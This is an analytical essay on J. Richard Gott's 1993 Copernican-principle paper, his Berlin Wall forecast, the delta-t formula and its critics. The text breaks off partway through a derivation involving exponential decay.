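# Gott's 1993 Copernican Principle Paper and the Berlin Wall Prediction

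## The 1969 visit to the Berlin Wall and the 1993 paper

The delta-t argument estimates how much longer something will last when you know only its present age. J. Richard Gott III, an astrophysicist at Princeton University, set it out in "Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects," published in *Nature* on 27 May 1993 (volume 363, pages 315 to 319). The argument assumes only that there is nothing special about the moment when you observe the thing. If so, Gott reasoned, there is a 95% chance that its future will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past.

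Gott was mainly interested in the human species. Assuming that *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, he estimated that it would survive for more than 5,100 years but less than 7.8 million years into the future. He also concluded that we are unlikely to colonize the Galaxy and that we probably have a larger population than the median intelligent species. He traces the idea behind these predictions to a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969.

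Gott has spent most of his career on cosmology and general relativity. The Space Show's biography, *Dr. J. Richard Gott*, mentions his work on cosmic strings, hypothetical threads of energy left over from the early universe that might permit travel into the past if they moved at nearly the speed of light. He wrote a popular book, *Time Travel in Einstein's Universe* (2001). He and Mario Jurić also found the Sloan Great Wall, a sheet of galaxies that Guinness World Records listed in 2006 as the largest structure in the universe. The assumption behind the delta-t argument also comes from cosmology.

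### The Copernican principle in cosmology

In the 16th century Copernicus argued that the Earth goes round the Sun, and so is not at the centre of the universe. Astronomers later turned this idea into a general rule. According to American Scientist, the astronomer Hermann Bondi coined the name "Copernican principle" in the mid-20th century, when he and two Cambridge colleagues were defending steady-state cosmology, a theory in which the universe has always looked much as it does now.

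Gott's *A grim reckoning* (1997), an article in *New Scientist*, defines the Copernican principle as "the supposition that one's location is unlikely to be special". His example is the expansion of the universe. Edwin Hubble observed roughly the same number of galaxies receding from the Earth in every direction. Cosmologists concluded that observers in every galaxy see the same thing. Hubble's observation seems to put our Galaxy at the exact centre of a great explosion, but they thought it would be presumptuous to suppose so.

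Gott justifies the rule by arguing that only a few of the places where an intelligent observer could be are special, so any given observer is more likely to be in an ordinary one. He then makes the same claim about moments in time. This is weaker than the steady-state idea that all times look alike, because a thing can change a great deal between its beginning and its end, and an observer may still be unlikely to see it close to either.

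### The visit and the forecast

According to Gott, he visited the Berlin Wall in the summer of 1969 while on holiday in Europe, between graduating from Harvard and starting further study in astrophysics at Princeton. The wall was then eight years old. Standing beside it, he wondered how long it would last. He had no special knowledge of East-West relations.

Gott reasoned that his visit had nothing to do with the Wall's history, since he had not come to see it go up or come down. He divided the Wall's whole lifetime, from building to demolition, into four equal quarters. A visitor arriving at a random moment has a 50% chance of landing in the middle two. At the start of that middle half, one quarter of the lifetime has passed and three remain, so the future is three times as long as the past. At the end, three quarters have passed and one remains, so the future is a third as long as the past.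 The Wall was eight years old, so it would last another 24 years in the first case and another 2 2/3 years in the second. Before leaving, Gott told a friend that there was a 50% chance of the Wall lasting more than 2 2/3 but less than 24 more years.

The predicted window ran from early 1972 to the summer of 1993. Scientific American's *How science helped bring down the Berlin Wall* dates the fall of the Wall to 9 November 1989, about twenty years after the visit. The fall surprised nearly everyone. The Daily Beast's *Berlin Wall* reports that the East German leader Erich Honecker had said the Wall would still be standing in 50 and even in 100 years. Gott writes that he was intrigued that his approach seemed to work, and that he "eventually" set out its logic for *Nature*.

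Gott gives less detail in the *Nature* paper. He writes that he first saw Stonehenge and the Berlin Wall in 1969, and he counts the Wall's fall as a success for the 95% limits, which are far wider than the ones he remembers giving his friend. He doesn't mention the friend or the 50% forecast. The two accounts are compatible, and Gott explained in 1997 that he had used 95% in the paper to follow the more usual scientific standard, under which a prediction should have at least a 95% chance of being right.

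Two years later Gott told the story again to the science writer Timothy Ferris. Ferris (1999), in *How to Predict Everything*, a profile published in *The New Yorker* on 12 July, describes the same holiday, the same division into quarters and the same even odds. The physicist Carlton Caves found the profile's claims astonishing and wrote one of the most detailed rebuttals of the method. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, quotes Gott's account at length and inserts the missing "two and" in the lower limit, which the magazine had printed as "two-thirds of a year".

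The tellings also differ slightly in how they mention Copernicus. In the words that Caves quotes, Gott recalls making the argument at the Wall "using the Copernican principle". In *New Scientist* he describes only the thought that nothing was special about his visit, and he brings in Copernicus later, when he turns to the human race. It is hard to tell from this whether Gott already had the cosmological principle in mind when he visited at 22 or supplied the name later, as a professor.

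### The evidence for the forecast

Both full accounts of the forecast come from Gott and date from after the Wall fell. Neither gives the friend's name or the friend's own memory of the conversation, and neither cites a letter, diary or note from before November 1989. Later retellings repeat the story without adding a witness. RetroForth, a programming site, has a worked example of the 50% calculation from William Poundstone's book *The Doomsday Calculation* (2019), using the same dates of 1961 for the Wall's construction and 1969 for the visit. Gott's recollection is therefore the only source for the reasoning at the Wall, the choice of 50% and the remark to the friend.

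The soundness of the reasoning doesn't depend on whether anyone spoke it aloud in Berlin. Anyone today can calculate the limits using the wall's age in 1969, which was eight years.

Whether Gott wrote the forecast down in 1969 matters to anyone who wants to count the Wall as a test of his method, because people tend to remember hits and forget misses. By Gott's own account, the hit prompted him to write the paper. Had the Wall stood until 2000, he would have had no success to report. Even a notarized forecast would not prove much, since the method gave it only an even chance of coming true.

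The same caution applies to a related story in Glanz's *New York Times* essay *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything* (2000). Glanz writes that Gott visited the Soviet Union in 1977 and took the state to be 55 years old. That age gives 95% limits of 17 months and 2,145 years on its future duration, and the Soviet Union fell 14 years after the visit. Glanz cites no record of a forecast from 1977 either.

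Gott does not rely on the Berlin Wall when he presents evidence for his method. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) lists many tests, from Broadway plays to heads of state, but omits the Wall. Many of these tests start from the day the *Nature* paper appeared, so at least the moment of observation is a matter of public record.

### Reception in 1993

Newspaper coverage focused on human extinction. Science Musings' *Astrophysicist's apocalyptic ideas are 95% meaningless* (1993), a column of 7 June, quotes an Associated Press headline that began with the word "Repent" and a more sober one from the *New York Times*, "Limits Seen on Human Existence". The column explains the argument with a phone book of 100 pages. If nothing is special about your name, there is a 95% chance of finding it between pages 2.5 and 97.5. The column then treats the book as the whole history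 of our species, past and future. If the 200,000 years so far have brought us to page 2.5, each page covers 80,000 years and 7.8 million years remain. If they have brought us to page 97.5, about 5,100 years remain. The column calls the argument simple and "essentially meaningless".

The columnist's reasons for that verdict are not equally strong. Any forecast's range widens as you demand more certainty, so it is no special fault of Gott's that, as the columnist points out, one could just as well claim 99% confidence in a future of between 1,005 and 39.8 million years, or 100% confidence in one between today and forever. The complaint about precision is fairer. Gott himself had noted that estimates of the age of our species ran from 100,000 to 250,000 years, and the lower figure would cut his limits to about 2,600 and 3.9 million years. The "5,100 years" in the news reports was more exact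 than the estimates behind it, though the rough scale holds.

A more serious objection in Science Musings is that technology may have made our own time unusual. The columnist guessed that people would create artificial intelligence superior to their own, perhaps within 100 years, and that technology might wipe us out early or reset the Copernican clock. Gott addressed this kind of objection in 1997. He argued that most people live in populous centuries, which produce many discoveries, so living among discoveries is not unusual. He added that if one of those discoveries were about to guarantee our lineage a billion years, nearly all its intelligent observers would live after that discovery, so it would be odd to find yourself living before it.

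Gott used the same reasoning to argue that we are unlikely to colonize the Galaxy, an argument Science Frontiers covered in its notice that summer. Colonizing the Galaxy would multiply our population by about a billion, which would place you among the first billionth of all humans. Gott puts the chance of that at about one in a billion. The notice also quotes his pessimism about the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. He did not expect to see a civilization in our Galaxy that had enclosed its star to capture the light.

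Other readers tried the formula out. Peter Landsberg, Jeff Dewynne and Colin Please, mathematicians at the University of Southampton, applied it in *Nature* on 30 September to Britain's Conservative government, then 14 years in power, and predicted that it would last between 4.3 months and 546 years more. Gott recalls doing the same for Canada in *Equinox* magazine in October, with limits of 3 and 4,914 years. He also received a friendly note from Henry Bienen, who with Nicolas van de Walle had studied 2,256 world leaders and found that time already in power was the best single predictor of how long a leader would stay. That finding supports the general idea that age helps predict future duration, but not Gott's particular numbers.

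*The Copernican Principle* (1993), an item in the American Physical Society's news digest, APS What's New, made fun of the paper. It reduces the argument to the near-truism that anything you observe has a 95% chance of being in the central 95% of its life. The writer concedes that readers will not be impressed, then applies Gott's method to his own theory. The paper was eight days old, so the theory would die between eight o'clock that evening and 20 April 1994. (Multiplying eight days by 39 gives 12 April; the writer seems to have used 40.) The theory outlived both dates, and Caves was still arguing against it in 2000.

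The joke is also flawed because eight days after publication is hardly a random moment in the life of a theory. A news digest covers a paper because it is new. Gott gives the same reason for not using his formula at a friend's wedding, where the guests have come to see the marriage begin.

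## The assumption that the moment of observation is not special

Gott's exception for wedding guests follows from how he words his assumption in *Nature*. He considers a thing that people can observe "only in the interval between times" t_begin and t_end, and calls the moment you observe it t_now. If there is nothing special about t_now, Gott writes, we expect it "to be located randomly in this interval".

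Gott's assumption combines three claims: that you have no reason to think your moment of observation is special, that the moment is random, and that it is equally likely to fall on any date in the thing's lifetime. The elapsed fraction, r, is the time since t_begin divided by the thing's total duration. Gott treats r as equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so r has a 10% chance of being below 0.1 and the same chance of being above 0.9.

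You can accept that a moment is random and still deny that r is uniform. Suppose a play runs for 20 weeks and sells 1,000 tickets a week in the first half of its run but only 250 a week in the second. A ticket stub picked at random has an 80% chance of coming from the first half. A commenter made this objection on *Against the Copernicans*, a 2007 post by the philosopher Brian Weatherson on the blog Crooked Timber, saying that Gott treats "randomly" as if it meant a random draw from a uniform distribution.

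Gott argues that an observer is probably not in a special place, because ordinary places outnumber special ones. This works only if observers are spread fairly evenly. If most of them were in the few special places, you could infer little about where you are from the number of places of each kind. So Gott has to assume from the start that an observer has something like an equal chance of being in any place, and he can't derive this merely from having no reason to think he is special.

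### When the assumption applies

The interval ends when the thing can no longer be observed, which may be before it ceases to exist. For the Berlin Wall, Gott sets t_end at the Wall's destruction or the departure of its last visitor, whichever comes first. He took Stonehenge to be about 3,868 years old when he saw it in 1969, which gives 95% limits of about 99 and 151,000 years on how much longer it will be observable. The stones themselves could stand longer, because they could outlast everyone who might look at them.

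Gott says that you can't use the formula to predict the Universe's future, because intelligent observers appeared only long after the Big Bang. No observers could have existed in the Universe's first million years, so t_now can't be a random moment in its whole history. At most, you could apply the argument to the period in which there are observers.

The argument also requires that the thing observed will end. If it lasts forever, its age is not a definite fraction of its total duration, and r is undefined. Monton and Roush (2001), in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, object that Gott assumes without justification that the human race will not last forever. Gott did argue in 1997 that if intelligent life descended from the Earth's lasted forever, it would be very special to observe it at an age so much smaller than the Universe's. But that argument also appeals to the Copernican principle, so it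 won't persuade anyone who doubts that the principle applies here.

Gott's assumption is stronger than his word "only" suggests. In *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, Nick Bostrom (2002) argues that Gott's method requires you to be convinced that your observation had to fall within the thing's lifetime, however long or short that turned out to be. Few tourists are in that position. Gott could have taken his holiday in Berlin before 1961 and found no Wall.

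Finally, you must lack better information about how long the thing will last. Gott accepts that a radioactive particle's age is irrelevant to its future if you know its decay rate. He prefers to predict a person's lifespan with actuarial tables, and recommends his formula for things like the human race, for which he thinks we have no such data. Bostrom replies that we have plenty of other information about the human race's prospects.

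Weatherson thinks this condition leaves few cases where the formula applies. He offered to bet against the formula on the iPhone, which was then three weeks old and, by the formula, had only an even chance of lasting another three weeks. When a commenter answered that there was something special about that moment, Weatherson replied that in that case he knew something special about pretty much everything. His complaint is fair for most of the amusing applications, but less so when you know only the thing's age.

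### Weddings and geysers

One minute after the vows at a wedding, the formula would give a 97.5% chance that the marriage will end within 39 minutes. Monton and Kierland (2006), in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, agree with Gott that the formula fails here, but they show that it does not always fail when an observer has come to witness a special moment.

Monton and Kierland imagine a visitor to Geyser Intergalactic Park who knows nothing about how long geysers shoot. Each geyser has a stopwatch showing how long it has been going. A ranger takes the visitor to see one geyser shoot purple liquid, which it does exactly once. The moment is special, but the visitor has no idea whether the purple phase comes early or late. They argue that the stopwatch is therefore as good a guide to how much longer the geyser will shoot as it would be at any other geyser.

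In another version, the visitor knows that all geysers last either an hour or many years, but not which. A tour bus takes the visitor to see a geyser start and leaves after a few minutes. The visitor learns nothing about how long geysers last, because the visitor would have seen the same thing in either case. Monton and Kierland call this an observational selection effect, meaning that the way the observation came about determined what the visitor would see.

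Now suppose the bus happens to pass a geyser that has been erupting for ten minutes. If eruptions last an hour, someone who passes during one has a one in six chance of catching its first ten minutes. If they last a century, the chance is about one in five million. The short age is now strong evidence for the shorter lifetime. The inference fails when the moment of observation is tied to a known stage of the thing's life, such as its beginning.

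The wedding example has a second problem, which would remain even if you came across the couple by accident. You already know that very few marriages end within minutes. Gott sometimes overlooks this kind of knowledge, as when he invites readers to forecast their current relationship. By his limits, a couple who have been together for ten years have a 2.5% chance of staying together for more than another 390 years.

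### Random moments and random observers

In the abstract of the *Nature* paper, Gott assumes that you are "a random intelligent observer". This is the same as observing at a random moment only if the number of observers stays constant.

Suppose an island community has 100 births in its first century, 200 in its second, 400 in its third and 800 in its fourth, and then dies out. A random moment in its history has a 25% chance of falling in the last century, but a random islander has a 53% chance of being born in that century, because 800 of the 1,500 births happen then.

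The two assumptions also lead to different forecasts. Suppose you are on the island at the end of the third century and don't know what will happen next. If this is a random moment, there is an even chance that the community will last at least another 300 years. If you are a random islander, there is an even chance of at least another 700 births, which at 800 births a century would take only about 88 years.

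The difference is much larger for the human race. Bostrom argues that Gott's method should use a "population clock", which advances with each birth. With about 60 billion births so far, the 95% limits are 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion more births. If the population settled at 12 billion people with 80-year lifespans, there would be 150 million births a year, and humanity would reach the upper limit in under 16,000 years, compared with the 7.8 million years Gott gets by counting years. Sober (2003), in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, points out that you can't be a random draw from both the years and the births unless the births are spread evenly over the years.

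Gott's figure of one in a billion for our chance of colonizing the Galaxy depends on counting observers. Counting years would give a much higher chance. If our descendants lasted a billion years, the first 200,000 years would be one part in 5,000 of the total.

Gott argues that "living things usually do not live up to their maximum potential", not that colonization is beyond our abilities. He also thinks that a significant fraction of all intelligent observers must still be on their home planets, since you are on yours, and that this is why extraterrestrials have not colonized us.

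Gott also shifts from random moments to random observers in his 1997 answer to the objection that new technology makes our era special. His answer is a good one for a random observer if most people live in populous, inventive centuries, but a poor one for a random moment, since almost none of the 2,000 centuries of human history so far have had anything like space travel or computers.

Gott also considered that we might create new intelligent species, including machines, and so improve our chances of survival. He answered with a question: "Why am I not an intelligent machine or genetically engineered?" If such descendants were going to fill the next billion years, he argued, you would probably be one of them. But this assumes that you could have been one. If intelligent machines had no experiences, finding yourself a human would not be surprising, however many machines came later. Gott would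 need to say which beings count as observers before he could rule out a long future for such descendants.

### Ignorance and equal probabilities

In *Future prospects discussed*, a 1994 letter to *Nature*, the biostatistician Steven Goodman objects to an earlier step in the argument, where Gott turns ignorance into a probability. Goodman says this step relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that if you have no reason to prefer one possibility to another, you should give them equal probabilities. But the answer then depends on how you describe the possibilities. If you know nothing about a duration T, you also know nothing about its square or its square root, and equal probabilities for one are unequal for the others.

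The limits for the Wall depend heavily on which quantity you assume is uniformly distributed. Gott treats the Wall's age in 1969 as equally likely to be any fraction of its total lifetime, which gives 95% limits of about two and a half months and 312 years on its future. If you instead treat the square of its age as equally likely to be any fraction of the square of its lifetime, the limits become about five weeks and 43 years. Goodman says that by taking higher and higher roots of T, you can conclude with 95% confidence that anything will last between zero and infinity. He thinks you can't draw meaningful conclusions without information.

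Another of Goodman's examples is less convincing. He says the principle would justify a 2/3 chance of a second head after a coin has landed heads once. That is absurd for an ordinary coin, which we know to be fair or close to it. But if you had no idea how a coin was weighted, and thought every possible bias equally likely, 2/3 would be the right answer.

Gott replied in *Nature* that some versions of the principle of indifference are valid and that the Copernican principle is one of them. Sober notes that this moves from a negative claim, that our position in time is not special, to a positive claim about sampling. A defender can support the positive claim by looking at how the observation came about. The timing of Gott's holiday depended on the university calendar, which had nothing to do with the Wall, and calendars measure time in years rather than squared years. That gives the defender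 some reason to prefer ordinary time to squared time.

On this defence, though, the equal probabilities come from knowing something about the visit. A commenter under Weatherson's post suggested that Gott would argue this, and the economist John Quiggin replied that the problem was finding a criterion for when such knowledge is good enough. Quiggin (2007), in *Towards a survival analysis for the Copernicans*, also thinks it silly to assume complete ignorance when we usually know something relevant. For instance, space agencies have missions scheduled years ahead, which makes a very early end to human spaceflight less likely than the formula implies.

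Weatherson argues that equal chances can't be the default for everything. Suppose that play A has been running for 20 weeks and play B for 10. By Gott's reasoning, B has an even chance of running for another 10 weeks. But the two plays have also been running together for 10 weeks, so by the same reasoning there is an even chance that both will run for another 10. These probabilities can be equal only if A is certain to survive whenever B does, which is absurd.

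One commenter answered that once you know A opened first, you are no longer seeing A at a random moment, because you can't be seeing it in the weeks before B opened. Another objected that someone who had never heard of B could still apply the formula to A. I think the example is a good objection to a rule that applies whenever you can't think of a reason it shouldn't, but it does not show that the assumption is wrong for any particular play.

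### Testing the assumption

Sober objects instead that random sampling is an empirical claim, which we should test before relying on it. Gott's usual evidence is that things end within his 95% limits, but these limits are so wide that almost anything would pass. Sober compares this to testing whether a coin is fair by checking that 100 tosses produce between 1% and 99% heads.

A better test would use the more specific predictions that follow from a uniform r. Among eight-year-old barriers that, like the Berlin Wall, were built by governments to separate people of the same culture, one in forty should last more than 312 more years, and another one in forty should last between 152 and 312 more. Sober doubts these predictions, and he also doubts that one in forty repressive regimes that reach the age of 50 last another 1,950 years. He hasn't counted the barriers or the regimes, but few candidates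 for the longer lifetimes come to mind.

Sober has some indirect evidence about species. The biologist Leigh Van Valen found that within various taxonomic groups, a genus or family's risk of extinction did not depend on how long it had existed, whereas Gott's assumption implies that older species will tend to outlast younger ones. Sober concedes that genera and families are not species, but concludes that we can't settle the matter without data. Gott offers his formula for use when there are no data, and Sober expects most biologists to answer that "you should go out and get some".

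Monton and Kierland think this is too strict, since data may be hard to get and you may want a prediction in the meantime. They ask what Sober would expect at two geysers, one of which has been erupting for seconds and the other for millions of years. If he draws no conclusions from age alone, he should be equally unsurprised to see either stop in the next few minutes, whereas most people would be astonished to see the ancient one stop.

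Monton and Kierland also consider how Sober might defend himself. He could say that, for all the visitor knows, most geysers in the park began millions of years ago and are all about to stop, so seeing an ancient geyser end would be common. They answer that there are many other possibilities in which seeing this would be surprising. They admit that Sober's refusal to predict is not irrational, but they don't share it.

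I find the geyser example persuasive as a reason to expect older things to last longer when you know nothing else about them. It doesn't support Gott's particular numbers, which Sober attacks in the case of the Wall. You could be amazed to see the ancient geyser stop and still think that far fewer than one in forty young border walls will last three centuries. Monton and Kierland trace the disagreement to the probabilities you give different lifetimes before you learn the thing's age. Sober wants evidence for those probabilities, while Gott is willing to choose them without any.

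## The delta-t formula and its 50% and 95% intervals

If you grant Gott that the elapsed fraction r is uniform, the limits follow by algebra. Write t_past for the thing's age when you observe it and t_future for how much longer it will last. Then:

r = t_past / (t_past + t_future)

Rearranging gives the total duration:

t_past + t_future = t_past / r

Subtract t_past from both sides, and you have the future in terms of the age:

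t_future = t_past × (1 − r) / r

There is a 95% chance that r lies between 0.025 and 0.975. At r = 0.025 the future is 0.975/0.025 = 39 times the past. At r = 0.975 it is 0.025/0.975, or 1/39 of the past. So, with 95% confidence:

t_past / 39 < t_future < 39 × t_past

The number 39 comes from 2.5% being one fortieth. In an interview with the US broadcaster PBS, Gott explains that if one fortieth of the history has passed, the other 39 fortieths remain. Every value of r is equally likely, so the argument doesn't involve a bell curve, though Glanz attributes the number to the area under one.

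If r is instead between 0.25 and 0.75, the future duration is between one third and three times the past duration. Gott used these 50% limits at the Wall.

Caves gives the limits for any confidence level f. If you leave out equal amounts at both ends, r lies between (1 − f)/2 and (1 + f)/2, and the formula becomes:

t_past × (1 − f)/(1 + f) < t_future < t_past × (1 + f)/(1 − f)

The factor is 19 for f = 0.9 and 199 for f = 0.99. Science Musings used the factor of 199 to get 39.8 million years for the human race.

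Something's remaining lifetime will be at least Y times its present age if (1 − r)/r is at least Y, which means r is at most 1/(1 + Y). Since r is uniform, the chance of this is 1/(1 + Y). Something therefore has an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has, and a one in ten chance of lasting at least nine times as long again.

The probability that something's future duration will be between a and b times its past duration is 1/(a + 1) − 1/(b + 1). Brian Weatherson takes this expression from Monton and Kierland. For Gott's 95% limits, a is 1/39 and b is 39, so the probability is 39/40 − 1/40 = 0.95.

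Under the formula, something has a one in 100 chance of lasting at least another 99 times its present age and a one in 1,000 chance of lasting at least another 999 times its present age. These chances shrink so slowly that the average future duration is infinite, even though the median equals the present age. The formula can therefore give a median or an interval, but not a finite expected lifetime.

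### The Wall at eight years old

When the Wall was eight years old, the 50% limits on its remaining life were 2 2/3 and 24 years, the figures Gott remembers giving his friend. The 95% limits were 8/39 of a year, or about 75 days, and 8 × 39 = 312 years.

For the summer of 1969, the one-sided form gives a 25% chance to each of four outcomes: the Wall would fall by early 1972, fall between then and 1977, fall between 1977 and 1993, or still be standing after that.

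The formula gives a 75% chance that the Wall would be gone by 1993, not the 50% confidence that Encyclopedia.pub attributes to Gott, because the Wall could also have fallen before the 50% window opened in 1972. The same entry correctly gives a 75% chance that Gott was seeing the Wall after the first quarter of its life, which is equivalent to a 75% chance that it would be gone by 1993.

Decision Science News' *Gott's Principle* calculates that the Wall would stand for another 152 years if Gott had seen it 5% of the way through its life, which is the upper limit of a 90% interval. The upper limit of a 95% interval uses 2.5% instead, which gives 312 years.

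### How close the forecast came to failing

From the Heart of Europe (2018), a personal blog, counts 10,315 days between the Wall's construction on 13 August 1961 and its opening on 9 November 1989. That is about 28.2 years, so about 28% of the Wall's life had passed when Gott visited. It stood for another 20 years, two and a half times its age at his visit. Under the formula, the chance of it lasting at least that long was about 28%.

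The 50% prediction would have been correct for a visitor on any date from early September 1968 to mid-October 1982, and the 95% prediction from late April 1962 to late February 1989. Gott visited less than a year after the start of the 50% period. If he had come on 13 August 1968, when the Wall was exactly seven years old, his 50% upper limit would have been 21 more years, and the Wall would have outlasted it by 88 days.

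Predictions made with the 50% limits are correct on half the dates in the life of any wall that eventually comes down, whether it stands for five years or 500. The fall of the Berlin Wall showed that Gott had visited on one of the dates when the prediction works, but it couldn't have changed the proportion of such dates.

### The other forecasts in the paper

Gott also applied the 95% limits to Stonehenge, the Soviet Union, the journal *Nature*, human spaceflight and *Homo sapiens*. The table adds the 50% limits for the same ages and gives each forecast's status as of December 2026.

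| Thing and date of observation | Age | 50% limits on its future | 95% limits on its future | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonehenge, 1969 | 3,868 years | 1,289 to 11,604 years | 99 to 151,000 years | Still there; has not reached either lower limit |
| Berlin Wall, 1969 | 8 years | 2 2/3 to 24 years | 75 days to 312 years | Fell after 20 years, within both |
| Soviet Union, 1977 | 55 years | 18 1/3 to 165 years | 17 months to 2,145 years | Ended after 14 years, within the 95% limits only |
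| *Nature*, 1993 | 123 years | 41 to 369 years | 3.15 to 4,800 years | Still publishing; past the 95% lower limit |
| Human spaceflight, 1993 | 32 years | 10 2/3 to 96 years | 10 months to 1,248 years | Continuing; past both lower limits |
| *Homo sapiens*, 1993 | 200,000 years | 67,000 to 600,000 years | 5,100 to 7.8 million years | Surviving; has not reached either lower limit |

Only the Wall and the Soviet Union have ended. Both ended within the 95% limits, but only the Wall did so within the 50% limits.

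Whether the Soviet Union's lifespan fell within Gott's 50% limits depends on when he made the estimate. Sober puts it in 1969, the year of the Wall visit, while Glanz dates it to Gott's visit to the country in 1977. The age of 55 fits the later date, since the Soviet Union was founded in December 1922 and was 46 in the summer of 1969. Its lifespan fell outside the 50% limits calculated from 1977. From 1969, the limits would have been about 15 and 138 more years, and the state lasted another 22, which is within them. Its lifespan fell within the 95% limits from either date.

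Gott's figure puts Stonehenge's construction at about 1900 BC. According to Gramling (2015), in *Benchmarks*, the chemist Willard Libby obtained a similar radiocarbon date, about 1848 BC, in 1952. Archaeologists now date the first earthworks to about 3000 BC, which would raise all the limits on Stonehenge's future lifetime by more than a quarter. Even with Gott's figure, Stonehenge won't pass its 95% lower limit until 2068.

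*Nature* passed the lower limit of its 95% forecast, 3.15 years, in the summer of 1996. The forecast can now fail only if the journal is still publishing in about the year 6790.

### Human spaceflight

Human spaceflight was 32 years old when the paper appeared and has now continued for another 33, so it has outlasted the median forecast. Gott specifies that the upper limit of 1,248 years is the total number of future years with spaceflight, regardless of any gaps between them.

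The limits grow as the human spaceflight programme ages, and the upper limit rises by 39 years for each year that people keep flying. When the programme was 37 years old, Gott told PBS that the limits were 11 months and 1,443 years. He repeated the argument when it was 48, in an essay that Centauri Dreams' *Space Exploration* quotes. At 65 years, the limits are 20 months and 2,535 years.

Gott uses his 1993 forecast for spaceflight to argue for colonizing space soon. The forecast's upper limit of 1,248 years is well below the lower limit of 5,100 years for our species, so he thinks we may lose the ability to leave the Earth long before we die out. In 2006, when spaceflight was 45 years old, Gott reasoned that it had an even chance of lasting at least another 45 years and proposed establishing a self-supporting Mars colony in that time. He estimated that repeating NASA's past launches would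 deliver 2,146 tons to the surface of Mars, and that a colony of eight people would need 501 tons. But by the same reasoning, spaceflight has an even chance of ending within those 45 years, so the deadline could easily be too late.

### *Homo sapiens* and other species

Adding the 200,000 years our species has already existed to the limits on its future gives a total lifetime of between 205,000 and 8 million years. Glanz mistakes this total for the future alone when he writes that humanity will probably last from 200,000 to 8 million years longer; the lower limit on our future is 5,100 years.

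Gott finds it significant that the total is consistent with the lifetimes of other species. He gives 1.6 million years for *Homo erectus*, 300,000 for the Neanderthals, 2.5 million for *Tyrannosaurus rex* and an average of 2 million for mammals. In the PBS interview, he suggests that as long as we stay on Earth, we face much the same risks as other species, despite our intelligence.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the range is so wide. If mammal species last 2 million years on average and their risk of extinction is constant, about 88% of them have total lifetimes between 205,000 and 8 million years. The range still wouldn't agree with the mammal average if our species were only 20,000 years old, because the upper limit on its total lifetime would then be 800,000 years.

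Gott also calculates that if we treated ourselves as a typical mammal species, the 95% limits on our future would be 50,000 and 7.4 million years. The upper limit hardly changes, but the lower one is about ten times higher. These limits don't depend on our species' present age, because with a constant risk of extinction, an old species is as likely to die out as a young one.

The mammal figures are uncertain. A passage quoted in the online forum post *If a typical mammalian species survives for ~1 million years* puts the typical lifetime of a mammal species at about one million years. If that is the average, the limits fall by half, to about 25,000 and 3.7 million years.

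The limits based on other mammals lie inside the limits based on our species' age alone, so the two forecasts don't conflict. Gott makes the same point about Bill Clinton's remaining time as president, for which the terms of earlier presidents gave narrower limits than Clinton's 127 days in office did. For our species, though, the narrower limits are an improvement only if we are like other mammals.

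Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use the same 200,000 years only to set an upper limit on the risk of human extinction from natural causes. They conclude that this risk is almost certainly below one in 14,000 per year and probably below one in 87,000. We would have had only about a 10% chance of surviving this long at a constant annual risk of one in 87,000, and less than one chance in a million at one in 14,000.

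Gott's formula implies a present risk of about one in 200,000 a year, which is compatible with both bounds. But the formula is supposed to cover every cause of extinction, including nuclear war, while Snyder-Beattie and colleagues limit their conclusion to natural causes. We can infer far less from our 200,000 years of survival about dangers that have existed for only a few decades.

### The cost of 95% confidence

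Gott moved from 50% to 95% to meet the usual scientific standard. In most experiments, a researcher can narrow a 95% interval by collecting more data. Gott has only one observation, the thing's present age, so he can gain confidence only by widening the interval.

The upper limit of the 50% interval is nine times the lower limit. This ratio rises to 1,521 at 95% and nearly 40,000 at 99%. Halving the chance of error roughly quadruples the ratio. For the Wall, the 50% interval gave a forecast of three to 24 more years, while the 95% interval allowed for a collapse that autumn or a wall still standing in 2280.

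The change didn't alter the underlying forecast, since both intervals come from the same set of probabilities. But checking only whether something ended within the 95% limits ignores most of those probabilities.

In 1996, Gott told Glanz there was a 95% chance that the Chicago White Sox, who had last won baseball's World Series in 1917, would not win it in the next two years but would win it before 5077 if the team still existed. The team won in 2005, within that range, and Gott counted the forecast as a success, although Caves calculated that Gott's formula had given the team only a 10% chance of winning by then. If all 30 major-league teams had been equally likely to win each year, the chance would have been 26%.

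## Whether the formula predicts anything once the age is known

A prior is the set of probabilities you give to a thing's possible total durations before you learn its present age. A posterior is the set you hold afterwards. You calculate the posterior with Bayes's theorem by multiplying the prior probability of each duration T by the chance of seeing what you saw if T were the true duration, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one.

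Gott's 1993 paper doesn't mention a prior. He assumes that the elapsed fraction r is uniform and derives limits on how much longer the Wall would stand directly from this. The main objection is that a uniform r gives the right probabilities only before you know the Wall's age, t_past. After that, they depend on your prior.

Suppose that walls like the one in Berlin face a constant risk of collapse and last ten years on average. The chance that an eight-year-old wall stands for at least another t years is then e^(−t/10). Its chance of lasting between 2 2/3 and 24 more years is e^(−0.267) − e^(−2.4), or about 68%. If such walls last 100 years on average, the chance is only about 19%. Gott's 50% would be right only if the average were about 3.9 or 26.5 years.

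Yet r is uniformly distributed in all these cases for someone who comes across a standing wall at a random moment. The table gives the chance that a wall's remaining life will be between one third and three times its age.

| Age of the wall at the visit | If walls last 10 years on average | If walls last 100 years on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 23% | 3% |
| 8 years | 68% | 19% |
| 20 years | 51% | 39% |
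| 40 years | 26% | 57% |
| 100 years | 4% | 67% |

The average over visits at every age is exactly 50% in both columns. But a visitor who knows the wall is eight years old needs the figure for eight-year-old walls, and no assumption about the timing of the visit provides it.

### Exponential decay and the Jeffreys prior

In 1994 *Nature* published a letter by P. Buch that made a similar point about exponential decay, in which the risk of ending never changes. Caves illustrates it with an excited atom that takes 20 minutes to decay on average. If someone excited the atom 15 minutes ago, the delta-t formula gives it a 20% chance of lasting at least another hour. The correct chance is about 5%, and it would still be about 5% if the atom had been excited 15 hours ago.

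This was awkward for Gott, because he had also derived the formula from exponential decay in *Nature*. For a decay rate λ, he starts with the probability density of each combination of past and future:

p(t_past, t_future) = λ² e^(−λ(t_past + t_future))

He then works out the chance that the future is at least Y times as long as the past:

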